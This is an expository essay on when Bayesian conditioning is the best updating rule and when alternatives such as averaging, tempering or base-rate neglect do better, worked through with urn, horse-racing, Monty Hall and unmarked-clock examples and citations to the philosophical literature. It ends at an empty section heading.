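# Is Bayesian updating always the best policy, and when do other rules do better?

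## What an updating rule is, and how two rules can be compared

Bayesian updating is a method for changing degrees of belief in response to evidence. Many statisticians, economists and philosophers treat it as the standard account of how a rational agent learns. The agent starts with a credence in each claim, a number from 0 to 1 that measures confidence in it, and the method specifies how the agent should revise those numbers after seeing evidence. Under certain conditions, an agent can provably expect to do at least as well by this method as by any other. People often depart from it, though, and in some settings they do better as a result. To identify those settings, we need to define what counts as a departure and what it means for one method to do better than another.

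### Two urns

Suppose a host has two urns. In urn A, three-quarters of the balls are red and the rest are blue; in urn B, only one-quarter are red. The host picks an urn out of sight and draws a ball from it at random. The agent has heard that the host prefers urn B, so their prior, the credence they hold before seeing the evidence, is 0.25 that the urn is A. The ball is red. The probability of drawing a red ball is 0.75 if the urn is A and 0.25 if it is B, and these are the likelihoods of the two hypotheses.

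The calculation is easiest in odds. The prior odds on A against B are 1 to 3, the likelihoods stand in the ratio 3 to 1, and the agent multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/3 × 3 = 1

Even odds correspond to a posterior (the credence after the evidence) of 0.5. A blue ball would have given odds of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or a credence of 0.1. If the host puts the red ball back and draws another red one from the same urn, the agent multiplies the odds by 3 again and reaches a credence of 0.75. Only the ratio of the likelihoods affects the update, so an observation that is equally improbable under both hypotheses leaves the credence unchanged, however improbable it is.

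### A theorem and a rule

Bayes' theorem is the equation behind this arithmetic:

P(A given red) = P(red given A) × P(A) / P(red)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.375, or 0.5. Every term is a credence the agent holds before the draw. The theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability, and it holds for anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability, including someone who never changes them.

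Conditioning is the further step of adopting, on seeing red, the old credence in A given red as the new credence in A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this step into two operations. The agent sets the credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1. Before the draw, the agent gives 3/16 to "A and red", 1/16 to "A and blue", 3/16 to "B and red" and 9/16 to "B and blue". Seeing red rules out both blue possibilities, and the other two rise from 3/16 to 1/2 each. The intuitive case for using a common factor is that seeing red does not favor either of two possibilities in which the ball is red, so the ratio between them should stay the same.

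An agent who saw the red ball and moved to 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B would therefore break no law of probability at any moment, since their credences sum to 1 both before and after the change. They would violate conditioning, but a defender of conditioning needs an argument about change over time, which the theorem alone does not supply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the major arguments of this sort support the norm that an agent who has a plan for responding to some piece of evidence should plan to condition on it. Whether the agent should then carry out the plan is a separate question. A plan that covers everything the agent might learn is a policy, and the difference between choosing a policy and reacting to news will matter later.

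Evidence can also leave the agent uncertain. If she glimpses the ball in bad light and becomes only 0.8 confident that it is red, she has not learned its colour with certainty and so cannot condition on it. The usual remedy, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, keeps the two conditional credences in A (0.5 given red, 0.1 given blue) and weights them by 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a credence in A of 0.42. When the agent is certain of the colour, this rule reduces to ordinary conditioning, and it is more an extension of the Bayesian rule than a rival to it.

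### Rules that are not Bayesian

An updating rule is any function that takes a prior and some evidence and returns new credences. Conditioning is the rule that sets each new credence equal to the prior credence conditional on the evidence. Douven and Schupbach (2015) point out in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism* that a theory of updating can make full use of probability without requiring conditioning.

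One simple family mixes the old credence with the Bayesian posterior:

new credence = (1 − γ) × old credence + γ × Bayesian posterior

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, trace this averaging rule to work by the psychologists Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards in the 1960s. With γ at 1 it is conditioning. A smaller γ produces under-reaction: at 0.5, the red ball takes the agent from 0.25 to only 0.375. A γ above 1 produces over-reaction, so that at 1.5 the same ball takes the agent to 0.625. (Large values need some limit. At γ = 2 a blue ball would lead to a credence of −0.05.)

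An agent can also make data count for less or more by tempering, which means raising the likelihoods to a power before applying Bayes' rule. A power of one-half turns the likelihood ratio of 3 into about 1.73 and gives a posterior of 0.37; a power of 2 turns it into 9 and gives 0.75. After one ball, the tempered posterior of 0.37 is close to the 0.375 from averaging, but the order of the balls matters only under averaging. An agent who tempers and sees one red and one blue ball returns to 0.25 in either order, as a Bayesian does. An agent who averages with γ = 0.5 ends at 0.271 after red then blue, and at 0.282 after blue then red.

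Agents can also misweigh the prior. Psychologists use the term base-rate neglect for giving too little weight to how common each hypothesis was initially. Someone who neglects the base rate completely treats the urns as equally probable, whatever they have heard about the host, so their probability becomes 0.75 after a red ball and 0.25 after a blue one.

This is close to a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores part of the available information. A cruder one puts all credence on whichever hypothesis fits the data best, which here means being certain of urn A after one red ball. Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) found the opposite tendency in an experiment, where people changed their beliefs too little. They estimated from the subjects' choices that the subjects misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their priors and acted as if they had missed 28% of all signals.

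Ortoleva (2024), in *Alternatives to Bayesian Updating*, groups non-Bayesian rules by their cause. In some models, a heuristic or a mistake biases people and makes their behaviour worse. In others, people come to doubt their original prior, or respond as well as they can to limits on perception, cognition or memory. Other models involve motivated belief, or an agent who picks new credences that minimise some distance. This grouping is useful because the same formula can have different causes. A non-Bayesian agent who answers 0.375 after a red ball may be careless, or may be sensibly allowing for a poor memory. Some agents also know that they depart from Bayes' rule. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008), in *Non-Bayesian updating*, model one who knowingly gives too much weight to the prior or to the data, and takes this into account when planning.

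### How to score a credence

Comparing updating rules requires a measure of how accurate a credence is. The Brier score is the squared difference between the credence and the truth, with truth counted as 1 and falsehood as 0. A credence of 0.75 in urn A scores 0.0625 if the urn is A and 0.5625 if it is B, and lower is better. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the agent's credence in what turned out to be true. With natural logarithms, the same credence of 0.75 gives a log loss of 0.29 if the urn is A and 1.39 if it is B. The two scores differ most for confident mistakes. An agent with zero credence in the truth gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log loss.

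Both are proper scoring rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines the term for a forecaster who announces a probability and then receives a penalty that depends on the outcome. The score is proper if forecasters can never lower their expected penalty by announcing something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if every other announcement raises it. Some natural-looking measures are improper, such as the plain distance between the announced probability and the outcome, without the square. Under that measure, a forecaster who believes rain has probability 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for announcing certain rain. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.21 for the honest announcement and 0.30 for the exaggerated one. Comparing updating rules with an improper score could therefore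 favour a rule that over-reacts, merely because exaggeration lowers the expected penalty.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. If the urn is A, then 75% of draws are red, and a forecaster who knows this has an average log loss of 0.562 per draw. A forecaster who predicts red with probability 0.5 has an average log loss of 0.693. The difference, 0.131, is the KL divergence. Swapping the two distributions changes the result, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Predicting 0.75 when the truth is 0.5 adds 0.144 to the average log loss.

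A forecaster with the true probabilities gets the best average score in the long run under any strictly proper score, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose it rains on one day in ten, and one forecaster always gives a 0.001 probability of rain while another always gives 0.3. The first does better on the Brier score, with an average excess over the perfect forecast of about 0.01 against 0.04, but the second does better on log loss, with an excess of 0.12 against 0.37. Both rankings are valid, because a proper score amounts to a weighted sum of losses over many yes-or-no decisions at different stakes, and log loss puts far more weight on the decisions where near-certainty matters.

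### What it means for a rule to do better

A score measures how good one credence is on one occasion. A rule applies on many occasions, in which the urn may be A or B and the ball may be red or blue, and people who compare rules disagree about how to combine the scores.

The traditional Bayesian way to compare rules uses the agent's own prior. The agent works out how each rule would do in each possible case, weights the results by their current credences, and prefers the rule with the best average. This average is the rule's expected utility. Economists calculate it for money, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes how philosophers calculate it for accuracy. By this standard, no rule does better than conditioning when the score is proper and the evidence is of the simple kind in the urn example.

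But the host picks urns in some particular way, whatever the agent thinks. A rule's performance in the actual environment is its average score, with each case weighted by how often it really occurs. Statisticians approach this through the rule's risk function, which *Lecture 2* (Zhang, 2020) defines as the average loss over the data with the true state held fixed. The urn example has two possible states, so each rule has two risks.

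The table gives the average Brier scores after one ball for three rules: conditioning from the prior of 0.25, averaging with γ = 0.5 from the same prior, and complete base-rate neglect.

| Rule | Urn is A | Urn is B | Host picks A 1 time in 4 | Host picks A 3 times in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.390 | 0.070 | 0.150 | 0.310 |
| Averaging | 0.463 | 0.058 | 0.159 | 0.362 |
| Base-rate neglect | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

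The column for one time in four matches the agent's prior, so it shows the results the agent expects, and conditioning does best there. If the rumour about the host is wrong and urn A comes up three times in four, conditioning does much worse than ignoring the rumour. Base-rate neglect beats conditioning when the host picks urn A more than about 37% of the time, and the sluggish averaging rule beats conditioning when the host picks it less than about 14% of the time. The agent would still rank conditioning first in all of these environments, because its ranking depends only on its prior.

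A Bayesian can reply that neglecting the base rate gives the same result as conditioning with a prior of 0.5, so the example shows a problem with the prior rather than the rule. Bayesians themselves disagree about which priors are acceptable. Subjective Bayesians allow any that obey the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians typically want credence spread evenly unless there is a reason to do otherwise, which would mean 0.5 here if there were no rumour. The reply is right, but it is of limited help to the agent, who cannot tell that the rumour is false. It also works only if conditioning with some prior would give the same results as the better rule, which has to be checked case by case.

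Comparing rules by worst-case performance requires knowing neither the agent's prior nor the host's habits. The preferred rule is the one whose highest risk is lowest. Conditioning from 0.25 has a highest risk of 0.390, which occurs when the urn is A. Base-rate neglect has a risk of 0.188 in both states, and no rule based on one ball can guarantee a lower figure. However, an agent who has good information about the host and ignores it scores 0.188 when it could have scored 0.150. The comparison also depends heavily on which states are considered, since one far-fetched possibility can determine the choice of rule.

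Sometimes one rule has lower risk than another in some states and higher risk in none, so we can prefer it without deciding how much each state matters. An exercise in the lecture slides *Statistical Decision Theory* asks students to estimate an unknown mean from several independent measurements, each with a variance of 1. Whatever the true mean is, the expected squared error is 1 using only the first measurement and 1/n averaging all n of them, so averaging is better by that measure. Comparisons this clear are rare, and the slides point out that many rules usually remain after ruling out those that another rule beats in this way. Choosing among the remaining rules requires either weighting the possible states or guarding against the worst one.

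## A free tip before a bet, where Bayes' rule is provably best

The strongest results in favour of conditioning concern an agent who can learn something for free before making a choice. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that such an agent never expects to lose by learning first, provided she conditions on what she learns and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Later theorems compare conditioning directly with other updating rules and show that it does best. A bet on a horse shows how the proofs work and what they assume.

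### What the tip is worth

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain Good's theorem with a horse named Red Rum. An agent can bet on the horse, gaining $1 if it wins and losing $1 if it doesn't, or stay out and get nothing. Before choosing, she can listen to a tipster, who will forecast a win or a loss. Ahmed and Salow don't specify the probabilities, so suppose she thinks the two forecasts are equally likely, and gives Red Rum a 0.8 chance of winning after a win forecast and a 0.2 chance after a loss forecast.

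Without the tip, her credence in a win is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the bet has an expected value of zero and she has no reason to take it. With the tip, she will bet if the forecast is a win, expecting to gain $0.80 − $0.20 = $0.60, and stay out if it is a loss. She expects a forecast of a win half the time, so the tip is worth 0.5 × $0.60 = $0.30 to her.

The tip is valuable only because it might change what she does. If she gave Red Rum a 0.9 chance after one forecast and 0.6 after the other, she would bet either way, and the tip would be worth nothing even though it changed her credence. A tipster who is usually wrong is as useful as one who is usually right, as long as she knows which kind she has. Good's theorem is about the average result, so the tip can still leave her worse off on a given day. By her own reckoning, one time in ten she will hear a forecast of a win, bet, and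 lose a dollar she would otherwise have kept.

### Good's proof

The table below shows how much each forecast contributes to the expected value of each act. For example, the agent has a credence of 0.4 in "forecast of a win, and Red Rum wins" and 0.1 in "forecast of a win, and Red Rum loses", so the forecast of a win contributes 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.30 to the expected value of betting.

| | Forecast of a win | Forecast of a loss | Total |
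|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act in each column | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

An agent who does not listen to the tip has to choose one of the first two rows, and the better total is 0. Listening lets the agent choose separately in each column, which raises the total to 0.30.

The general proof works the same way. Let h be a state that affects the payoffs, p something the agent might learn, and a(h) the payoff of act a in state h.

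1. An agent who does not look picks a single act, a\*, with the highest value of Σₕ Cr(h) a(h), where Cr is her credence. Exactly one p is true, so Cr(h) is the sum of Cr(h and p) over every p. The value of a\* therefore splits into parts, one for each p, of the form Σₕ Cr(h and p) a\*(h).
2. An agent who looks and learns p conditions on it, then picks the act with the highest value of Σₕ Cr(h given p) a(h). Beforehand, she weights that value by her credence in learning p. Since Cr(p) × Cr(h given p) = Cr(h and p), the act she picks also has the highest part for p.
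3. The act a\* is still available after she learns p, so the act she picks there has a part at least as large as a\*'s. Adding up over every p gives the theorem:

Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h and p) a(h) ≥ maxₐ Σₚ Σₕ Cr(h and p) a(h)

In words, the sum of the maxima is at least the maximum of the sums. The two are equal only if one act is best whatever she learns. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. A government that can choose a different tax regime for each state will raise total income at least as much as one that must choose a single regime for the whole country, because it could choose that single regime everywhere.

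### Conditioning against other rules

Good took conditioning for granted and asked whether an agent should look at the evidence. In 1976 Peter Brown asked which updating rule she should want to guide her later choice, given that the evidence will arrive anyway. Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives a short version of Brown's proof. For each possible piece of evidence, conditioning leads the agent to an act that is best when the possibilities still open are weighted by her prior credences, so no other rule can lead her to a better act by those weights. Summing over the possible pieces of evidence shows that conditioning has at least as high an expected utility, by her prior credences, as any other rule. The proof holds even if the available options depend on which evidence arrives.

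The averaging rule from the urn example shows why Brown's result is only that conditioning does "at least as well" as other rules. With γ = 0.5, an agent who hears a forecast of a win moves from 0.5 to 0.65 instead of 0.8. At even money this makes no difference, because she bets either way. But suppose a ticket that pays $1 if Red Rum wins is on sale for $0.70. An agent who conditions buys it and expects to make $0.10, while the agent with γ = 0.5 turns it down. With γ = 1.5, the agent would move to 0.95 and might pay $0.90 for the same ticket, which is worth only $0.80 according to her own prior conditioned on the forecast. Any departure from conditioning can be harmless in a particular decision, but for each departure there is some decision in which the agent, judging by her prior, would expect to do worse than if she conditioned.

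Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, replaced money with accuracy. In their version, the "act" is to adopt a set of credences, and the payoff is the score those credences receive. They proved that conditioning is the only updating rule that maximises expected accuracy, provided mainly that the evidence comes from a partition and the score is strictly proper. The proof is almost the same as Brown's. Once the agent has learned p, expected accuracy is calculated from her credences conditional on p, and a strictly proper score makes it higher for those credences than for any others. A rule that departs from conditioning therefore has lower expected accuracy in at least one case and higher in none.

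After the racing tip forecasts a win, holding credence q in a win has an expected Brier penalty of 0.16 + (q − 0.8)². Conditioning sets q to 0.8, which gives a penalty of 0.16. Moving to 0.65 or 0.95 instead raises the penalty to 0.1825, and ignoring the tip and staying at 0.5 raises it to 0.25. No other credence ties with conditioning, because the Brier score covers decisions at every price, including those between 0.65 and 0.80, where the sluggish agent decides wrongly.

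### A guaranteed loss

In a third argument, a bettor takes money from anyone who plans to depart from conditioning. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and a Dutch strategy spreads such a set over time. The philosopher David Lewis devised the argument, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Skyrms sets out the bets in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (1993).

Suppose the sluggish agent buys and sells at prices that match her credences, and the bettor knows her credence will move to only 0.65 after a forecast of a win. Before the forecast, he sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair. If the forecast is a win, he buys the first ticket back at her new price.

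| Ticket | Price today | She receives after a forecast of a loss | She receives after a forecast of a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 if the forecast is a win and Red Rum wins | $0.40 | 0 | $0.65 (from the sale) |
| $0.80 if the forecast is a loss | $0.40 | $0.80 | 0 |
| $0.15 if the forecast is a win | $0.075 | 0 | $0.15 |
| Total | $0.875 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

She loses 7.5 cents whatever happens. In general, the loss is the gap between the conditional credence and the planned one (here 0.15), times the credence in the evidence (0.5). An agent who plans to over-react and move to 0.95 loses the same amount if the bettor buys the first two tickets from her at the start, instead of selling them to her, and she later pays 95 cents to cover the bet on Red Rum.

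This cannot happen to an agent who conditions on the evidence. As Skyrms explains, a bettor who trades with her before and after she sees the evidence could get the same result by trading only before it, and nobody can make a Dutch book at a single time against credences that obey the laws of probability.

### What each argument takes for granted

The three arguments rely on different assumptions about value. The Dutch strategy argument adds up winnings from separate bets, so it assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent. Brown's argument involves only one later decision and can use any utilities. Greaves and Wallace's argument needs no decisions, but it does need a strictly proper score. In *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew (2019) points out that the standard versions of all three also assume that the rule gives exactly one answer for each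 piece of evidence.

Without that assumption, the Dutch strategy argument proves much less. Suppose an agent's plan allows her to assign a win a probability of either 0.7 or 0.9 after a forecast of a win, and either 0.1 or 0.3 after a forecast of a loss, with no settled way of choosing. Conditioning permits none of these probabilities. Yet no bettor can guarantee a profit from her, because her prior is a weighted average of the posteriors she might adopt. She behaves like someone who conditions on the forecast and another detail, such as the tipster's tone of voice.

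The other two arguments can rule out this plan if we score a permissive rule by the average result of the answers it allows. Her expected Brier penalty is then 0.17, against 0.16 for conditioning. But Pettigrew considers it equally reasonable to treat "she ends up at 0.7" and "she ends up at 0.9" as separate possibilities about which her prior is silent. We can then fill in her prior so that the permissive plan looks optimal, and he knows of no argument that forbids this. This problem does not arise for rules that give a single answer, such as averaging or tempering.

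Pettigrew also lists three assumptions that the most common approach needs to connect planning to condition with actually conditioning: the agent always knows in advance which partition her evidence will come from, rationality requires her to make a plan, and rationality requires her to follow the plan when the evidence arrives. Philosophers have denied each of these, and Pettigrew himself has denied the last.

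An argument that Pettigrew first made with Hannes Leitgeb avoids the gap by starting after the evidence is in. The agent sets aside the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out and compares credences by their accuracy over the rest, weighted by her prior. If accuracy is measured by a strictly proper score, the conditional credences do best. Dmitri Gallow objected that someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to ignore the excluded possibilities. Pettigrew gave up the argument for a time, then defended it again in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). He replied that such a person wants to be accurate in the actual world, and the evidence has shown that the actual world is not among the excluded possibilities.

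### Refusing the bets and rethinking the evidence

Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos reject the whole approach in *Against Conditionalization* (1988, published in *Synthese* in 1990). Their simplest objection is that nobody has to accept the bets. Whatever her credences, an agent can see by logic alone that a set of bets guarantees a loss, and turn it down.

Skyrms answers a version of this objection from the philosophers Patrick Maher and Isaac Levi. Suppose the sluggish agent foresees the sure loss and refuses all three tickets. If the forecast is then a win, the bettor offers her $0.65 for a ticket that pays $1 if Red Rum wins, and she sells because she now thinks the price is fair. By the credences she held before the forecast, that ticket is worth $0.80 if the forecast is a win. So when she refuses the tickets, she expects to lose 15 cents half the time, or 7.5 cents on average, which is the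 same as the sure loss. If the bettor adds a tiny bonus to every trade, she will prefer the sure loss because it comes with more bonuses. The bettor has a reason to make the later trade, since if he conditions from the same prior, he expects to profit from it.

The Dutch strategy works only against an agent who has a settled updating rule and will trade at the prices that rule gives her. Bacchus and colleagues argue that real people do not know how they will change their minds, so a bettor has no rule to exploit. Skyrms agrees that the theorem does not show that anyone must have an updating rule. The Dutch strategy is therefore a good argument against planning to depart from conditioning, but a poor one against doing so without a plan.

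Bacchus and colleagues also describe a case in which departing from conditioning looks sensible. Two evenly matched runners are about to race, and the agent is almost certain they will tie. She gives each the same tiny chance of winning, say 0.0017. She knows that the second runner desperately needs to win to save his dying daughter, but she has always thought that motivation matters little in a race. Then she learns only that one of them won. Conditioning would give each runner a probability of 0.5. Instead, she decides that she must have underrated motivation and that the second runner is more likely to have won.

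A Bayesian can reply that she had the wrong prior. If she would take a decisive result as evidence that motivation matters, then the second runner deserved a higher credence than the first all along. With 0.0024 for him and 0.0010 for his rival, conditioning on a decisive result would have taken her credence in him to about 0.7. Bacchus and colleagues concede that revised priors can account for any change of belief after the fact, but they take this as a sign that the norm has little content. But the reply assumes an agent who has already worked out what she would think after every possible result, and few people have. She is sensible to correct an opinion she had not thought through, but in doing so she repairs her prior. She does not gain a rule that she could have adopted before the race and expected to beat conditioning.

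Their other example does involve a planned departure. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a formula for predicting from past frequencies, in which a constant, λ, controls how quickly data override the starting probabilities. He also considered letting λ grow with the square root of the sample size. In Bacchus and colleagues' example, an agent who has observed four objects has a credence of 0.5 that the sixth will have some property if the fifth does. After she sees that the fifth has it, λ has changed and her credence becomes 0.492. A bettor could exploit the difference, but by the formula above he would make only about a third of a cent on a $1 ticket. Bacchus and colleagues regard the change as sensible flexibility. A Bayesian could get similar flexibility, without being exploitable in this way, by spreading credence over several values of λ and updating those credences on the data.

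### The five conditions

The proofs in favour of conditioning need four conditions, which the racing bet satisfies.

1. The evidence is transparent. The things the agent might learn form a partition, and when she learns one of them she can tell which. Good's first step depends on this, and so do the Dutch strategy theorems. According to Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, they need the assumption that an agent who might learn one thing could not instead have learned something else compatible with it. A quick glance at an unmarked clock may break this condition.
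2. The agent chooses by expected utility, both when she evaluates a policy and when she acts on the evidence. In the accuracy version, she maximises the expected value of a proper score.
3. Payoffs depend only on the act and the state. A winning bet pays $1 whichever forecast came before it, and whether or not she listened. If the bookmaker sees her talking to the tipster and shortens the odds, the proof no longer applies.
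4. Updating is free and feasible. The agent pays nothing in money, time or lost opportunities, and can work out the answer. At a price of 35 cents she should decline the tip, which is worth only 30.

With these four in place, conditioning is best according to the agent's own prior, but that prior may be wrong, as it was when the rumour about the urns was false. Suppose someone has bribed the tipster, so that Red Rum wins only 40% of the time after a forecast of a win. She still raises her probability of a win to 0.8 and bets, losing an average of 20 cents each time. Since she hears that forecast half the time, listening costs her an average of 10 cents per race, whereas she would have lost nothing by not betting. Her average Brier penalty after that forecast is 0.40, compared with 0.25 if she had ignored the tip.

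The fifth condition is therefore that the prior fits the environment, so that the policy that is best by the agent's own lights is also best in fact. The fit need not be perfect. As long as Red Rum wins more than half the time after a forecast of a win, betting on that forecast makes money, even if the true figure is 0.6 and she believes 0.8. Accuracy requires a closer fit, because any error in her conditional credences adds to her penalty. Conditioning does not always repair a bad prior. Bacchus and colleagues point out that if someone starts with unreasonable beliefs, there is no telling when, if ever, conditioning will make them reasonable.

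### Credences that cover a range

Some philosophers think that an agent with little evidence should not have a single number as her credence. They represent her beliefs with a set of probability functions, and she updates each one by conditioning. Learning something can make her credences less precise, an effect known as dilation.

Suppose she is about to toss a fair coin and a mystery coin. She knows nothing about the mystery coin, so its chance of heads, m, could be anything from 0 to 1. After the toss, someone looks at both coins and tells her only whether they match. For every value of m, the probability of a match is 0.5m + 0.5(1 − m) = 0.5, and the probability that both coins land heads is 0.5m. If she hears that they match, her credence that the fair coin landed heads goes from exactly 0.5 to 0.5m/0.5 = m, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1. If she hears that they don't match,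 it becomes 1 − m, which covers the same range. She knew beforehand that either answer would have this effect on her credence.

She can now buy a ticket for $0.40 that pays $1 if the fair coin landed heads. Before she hears whether the coins match, the ticket's expected profit is 10 cents for every value of m. Afterwards, it could be anything from −40 to +60 cents. If she is cautious and judges each act by its worst expected value, she will turn the ticket down. Foreseeing this, she would pay up to 10 cents not to hear whether the coins match, which contradicts Good's theorem.

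In a 2016 paper, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that whether free evidence can be bad depends on how agents with imprecise credences should make a series of decisions. They prefer theories that merely permit such agents to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to. For example, a rule could allow any act that is best for at least one value of m. The agent could then buy the ticket or leave it after hearing the answer, and would not be obliged to avoid the answer.

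The loss in this example comes from the agent's cautious rule of judging acts by their worst expected value. For any single value of m, an agent who conditions and then maximises expected utility expects to make at least 10 cents. By her own standard, the cautious agent would do better if she refused to update and kept her credence in the fair coin at 0.5, because she would then always buy the ticket. But refusing would help only by protecting her from her later caution, so the example counts mainly against her cautious rule and only secondarily against conditioning.

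### Agents who dislike risk

A precise credence doesn't protect an agent who departs from expected utility in another way. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, an agent values a gamble by starting from its worst outcome and adding each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. When r(x) = x, this is expected utility. When r(x) = x², the agent gives unlikely improvements less weight, and a half chance of 10 units is worth only 2.5.

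Suppose an agent with r(x) = x² is offered the racing tip. After a forecast of a win her credence is 0.8, and she values the bet at −1 + 0.8² × 2 = $0.28, so she takes it. But before she hears the tip, listening gives her a 0.1 chance of losing $1, a 0.5 chance of getting nothing and a 0.4 chance of winning $1. She values that prospect at −1 + 0.9² + 0.4² = −$0.03, so she would pay up to 3 cents not to hear the tip. She would also prefer to be a sluggish updater, because her credence after a forecast of a win would then be only 0.65 and she would not bet, which guarantees her $0.

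Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020), in *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, found the same pattern for accuracy. Under ordinary proper scores, an agent who dislikes risk prefers other credences to her own even before any evidence arrives, so they use scores adapted to r, under which she prefers her own. By these scores, the policy she should consider best in advance is almost never conditioning. In one example, r(x) = x² and conditioning on a piece of evidence will move her credence in some claim from 0.75 to either 0.7 or 0.8, with equal probability. The best policy is to stay at 0.75 in both cases. Under their adapted version of the Brier score, staying has a risk-weighted penalty of 0.375, compared with 0.385 for conditioning.

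They nonetheless conclude that the agent should condition once she has the evidence. If she compares credences only over the possibilities that remain, as in Leitgeb and Pettigrew's argument, the conditional credence is best for her too. They argue that she should not go back to her earlier policy, because anyone with her attitude to risk must sometimes abandon earlier policies anyway. Their example, adapted from the economist Maurice Allais, is a lottery with 100 tickets. The agent chooses between Safe, which pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11, and Risky, which pays nothing on ticket 1 and $5 million on tickets 2 to 11. The other 89 tickets pay the same under both. Many people choose Safe if those tickets pay $1 million each and Risky if they pay nothing, and Buchak's theory is meant to allow this. But suppose the agent will learn whether her ticket is between 1 and 11 before she chooses.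 If she learns that it is, the other 89 tickets no longer matter and the two versions of the lottery are the same, so in one of them she has to go against the choice she had planned.

This is no objection to conditioning as a response to evidence that has already arrived. The fault lies with the agent's preferences, which rank a plan one way beforehand and its remaining steps differently later. But as a policy chosen in advance, conditioning does worse than an alternative by her own standard. Whether that matters depends on whether she should stick to a plan that looked best when she made it. Defenders of "resolute choice" think she should. Campbell-Moore and Salow find that implausible, but don't argue the point at length.

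## Reading an unmarked clock, where evidence does not say what it is

In the racing tip example, the agent heard exactly one of the possible forecasts and could tell which one it was. In other cases, the things she might learn overlap, and conditioning on what she learns can leave her worse off than learning nothing. The Monty Hall problem has this structure, but she can easily avoid the mistake there.

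### Monty Hall

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the others hide goats, and she thinks each door is equally likely to hide the car. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other two doors to show a goat, and tosses a coin to choose between them if both hide goats. The contestant picks door 1, the host opens door 3, and she may now switch to door 2.

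If she conditions on "there is a goat behind door 3", she rules out door 3 and scales up her credences in the other two doors equally. Each gets 1/2, so she has no reason to switch. If she conditions on "the host opened door 3", she also takes into account that the host had a 1/2 chance of opening it if the car is behind door 1, and was certain to open it if the car is behind door 2. Her credences become 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2, so she should switch, and contestants who switch win two-thirds of the time.

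"There is a goat behind door 2" and "there is a goat behind door 3" don't form a partition, because both are true when the car is behind door 1. "The host opened door 2" and "the host opened door 3" do form one. A Bayesian can reply that the contestant should condition on everything she has seen, which includes the door the host opened.

Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, points out that a contestant who conditions only on the goat gets an odd result. Her credence in her own door will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever door the host opens, and she can predict this before he opens it. Gallow also retells an example in which someone uses the same mistake to become more confident that she is popular. Her credence starts at 1/3. A friend who knows the truth puts a ball under the middle one of three cups if she is popular, and tosses a coin to choose between the outer two if she isn't.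 The friend then lifts an empty outer cup. If the person conditions only on that cup being empty, her credence rises to 1/2, and repeating the game takes it to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. If she conditions on the friend having lifted that cup, it stays at 1/3.

### A glance at the clock

Some philosophers think that ordinary perception can produce overlapping evidence with no such easy remedy. Their standard example comes from Timothy Williamson. In Ahmed and Salow's version, an unmarked dial has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, numbered here 0 to 59. The agent begins with a credence of 1/60 in each, and a glance lets her place the hand only to within one position. If it points at 52, her evidence is that it is at 51, 52 or 53. If it points at 53, her evidence is that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

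Suppose the hand is at 52. If she conditions, she gives probability 1/3 to each of 51, 52 and 53. Two of these are odd, so she becomes 2/3 confident that the hand is at an odd number, when it is actually at an even one. She is misled in the same way wherever the hand points, because the neighbours of an even number are odd, and vice versa.

Suppose she can buy a bet on odd or a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if it wins. Before looking, she values each bet at 50 cents and buys neither. After the glance she values the bet on odd at about 67 cents, so she buys it and loses her 60 cents. She knows before she looks that she will lose 60 cents wherever the hand points. Her Brier penalty for parity (whether the number is odd or even) rises from 0.5² = 0.25 to (2/3)² = 0.44. The glance does help her estimate the position itself, lowering her log loss from 4.09 to 1.10.

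She knows that "51, 52 or 53" is her evidence only when the hand is at 52, but she can't use this fact to correct the error because she doesn't know that this is her evidence. As far as she can tell, the hand may be at 53 and her evidence may be "52, 53 or 54". Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, calls a piece of evidence transparent if the agent is certain in advance that she will learn it if and only if it is true, and opaque otherwise. "51, 52 or 53" is opaque because it is also true when the hand is at 51 or 53, where she would learn something else.

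This is why Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility does not apply to her. His proof weights each possible piece of evidence by her prior credence in it, and those weights should add up to 1. The clock has 60 overlapping pieces of possible evidence, each with a prior credence of 1/20, so the weights add up to 3.

### Could anyone be in this position?

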